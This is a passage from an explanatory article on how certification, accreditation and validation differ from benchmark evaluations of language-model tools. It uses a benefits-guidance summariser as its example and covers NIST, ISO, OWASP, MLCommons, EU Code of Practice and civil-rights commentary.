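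| Certification | A formal statement by an independent third party that something meets specified requirements | A certificate that this version of the tool meets a published standard for summaries |
| Accreditation | A formal statement by an independent third party that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial | Official recognition of the laboratory that tested the tool |
| Endorsement | A recommendation | A minister praising the tool |

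A supplier's own statement that its product meets a standard is a declaration, not a certificate, even if it is true. Accreditation applies to whoever does the testing, so a supplier that advertises "tested by an accredited laboratory" hasn't said whether its product passed.

The term closest to "fit for this use" is validation, which means confirming with objective evidence that something fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The glossary of NIST's ARIA report takes this definition from another international standard, ISO 9000. Someone has to write down the requirements for that use before validation is possible, and most benchmark reports don't do this.

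### What certification adds

Imagine a scheme that certifies tools for summarising benefits guidance. It would need several things that an ordinary evaluation can do without.

The scheme has to define what counts as a correct summary, which kinds of documents it covers, and which version of the tool the certificate applies to.

Someone has to set the pass mark and decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose the pass mark is 90 out of 100. A tool with a true accuracy of 88% would pass by luck about a third of the time. With three attempts, each on new documents, it would pass at least once about 70% of the time. The scheme could limit the number of attempts, or require the whole confidence interval to be above 90%, which would take a score of at least 96.

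The certifier shouldn't depend on the supplier's approval. Full independence is hard to arrange because suppliers usually pay for certification, and a certifier that fails too many of them may lose business. Accreditation is partly meant to control this conflict of interest.

**Surveillance** means that the certifier checks again after the first decision, at intervals or when something changes. For language models the intervals might have to be short, since a supplier can update a hosted model overnight.

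**Withdrawal.** The certifier can take the certificate away, and has to let people know when it does.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) adds that certifiers need results that are reproducible under adversarial conditions and a chain of custody, which is a record of who handled the test materials and results. A certifier can't take a supplier's word about which version it provided, as an evaluator with an honest supplier can, because a supplier that wants the certificate could submit a better version than the one it sells.

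Certification can't fix a bad test. If the benefits scheme scored summaries only on their main points, certified tools could still leave out deadlines, even with an independent certifier, a strict threshold and frequent checks. The certificate might also make matters worse, because people would stop checking the summaries. A scheme should have good evidence of construct and external validity before it issues certificates. The reviews of existing benchmarks suggest that this evidence is often missing.

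### Schemes that already exist

Organisations can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, including policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. The certificate covers an organisation's processes, not how well its models perform. A certified supplier could still sell a tool that omits eligibility conditions, although a well-run company should be more likely to notice and correct the problem.

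A buyer should also check who issued a certificate. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has written a security standard for applications that use language models. An early version of OWASP's *Assessment and Certification* says that OWASP doesn't certify any vendors, verifiers or software. Other companies may assess products against the standard as long as they don't claim official OWASP certification, and the document tells buyers to be cautious about such trust marks. So a product can carry a mark with the standard's name even if OWASP has never examined the product or the company that assessed it.

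The US government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 doesn't give buyers a certificate they could check either. It tests the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House has not disclosed the framework's metrics or when companies will start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

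### Disclaimers, grades and codes

Most evaluation programmes say plainly that they don't certify anything. TAIRC states that it does not certify systems or issue regulatory approvals, and that declaring a model safe or reproducible isn't its job. In its announcement of AI 800-3, NIST named several commercial models and added that naming them did not imply that it recommends or endorses them, or that they are the best available. Such disclaimers are accurate and protect the publisher, but a reader who sees only a chart of the results won't see them.

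MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, comes closer to certification. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent" according to how often they give unsafe answers, and many of its prompts are private. The top grade requires unsafe answers to be very rare, but most of the others are relative to a set of reference models. A "Good" chatbot gives roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference models do, which may still be too many for a school or a bank. TAIRC notes that MLCommons can change or invalidate its published results and records when it does, which resembles the power to withdraw a certificate.

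The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead requires evaluations themselves to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. According to the Network, these requirements come from an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter. An evaluation is internally valid if its result reflects what the model did rather than a faulty scoring rule or leaked questions. The requirements cover much of the argument from score to use, which no disclaimer does. But the chapter is about the severe risks that the most capable models might pose, so a company could satisfy it without testing whether its model can summarise benefits guidance. Signing is also only a commitment by the company, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

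### When buyers and insurers treat a score as a certificate

All this care over wording may make little difference if the people who use the scores ignore it. The Box Commons told NIST that evaluation results increasingly feed into credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. It names Armilla AI and Relm Insurance as insurers that already use evaluation data to set prices for AI liability cover, though it gives no details of how they do so. It argues that NIST's draft speaks mainly to technical readers and should also help those who may not understand a confidence interval. (The Box Commons promotes independent credentials for the behaviour of AI agents, so it has an interest in how NIST responds.)

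An insurer may be right to use scores in this way, because it covers many customers and only needs the score to predict losses on average. If 3% of customers with high-scoring tools make a claim each year and 6% of those with low-scoring tools do, the insurer can charge the second group more, even though some high-scoring tools will fail badly. The benefits office has only one tool and bears the consequences if that tool fails. But the insurer needs several years of claims to find out whether scores predict losses at all, and until then it relies on the same untested premises as everyone else.

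TAIRC warns that people often drop a score's conditions when they copy it into slides or press releases. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating a limitation in the same sentence as the score, where it is harder to lose than in a footnote. TAIRC also recommends that the evaluator record who may approve a decision based on the result, which threshold applies, and what the result does not authorise. A buyer can still ignore these limits, but couldn't later claim that they were not stated.

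The Box Commons recommends that NIST also discuss how its practices apply when a certifier uses the results, and give guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. The second request seems easy to justify, since everyone who relies on an old score has to decide whether to repeat the evaluation. The first is riskier, because some companies would probably start issuing certificates based on unvalidated benchmarks and cite NIST as their authority. NIST could reduce this risk by listing what a certifier needs in addition to a benchmark result, such as a justified threshold and evidence from real use.

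Civil rights groups are more worried about what a good score can miss. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to potential buyers. The joint letter that EPIC signed, NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draws on this test. NFHA concluded that even a well-executed evaluation can miss the most important harms if its designers don't think about discrimination when deciding what to measure. When people checked the raw data by hand, they also found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

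The letter asks NIST to recommend stricter standards for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare. Evaluators in these fields would report results separately for each legally protected group, supplement their benchmarks with human review, red teaming and field tests, and keep monitoring the system after its release. This would be expensive for small organisations, and NIST's guidance is voluntary, so some would ignore it. But unlike a better disclaimer, the stricter standards would address the weak premises directly.

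NFHA and its co-signatories also ask for recommendations on what to do when an evaluation finds that a system causes harm or is unfit for its purpose. The benefits office could decide this before its pilot begins. For example, it might decide that if a missing condition leads to a wrongly refused claim, it will switch the tool off and have staff reread the original guidance for every claim decided with the tool's help that month.
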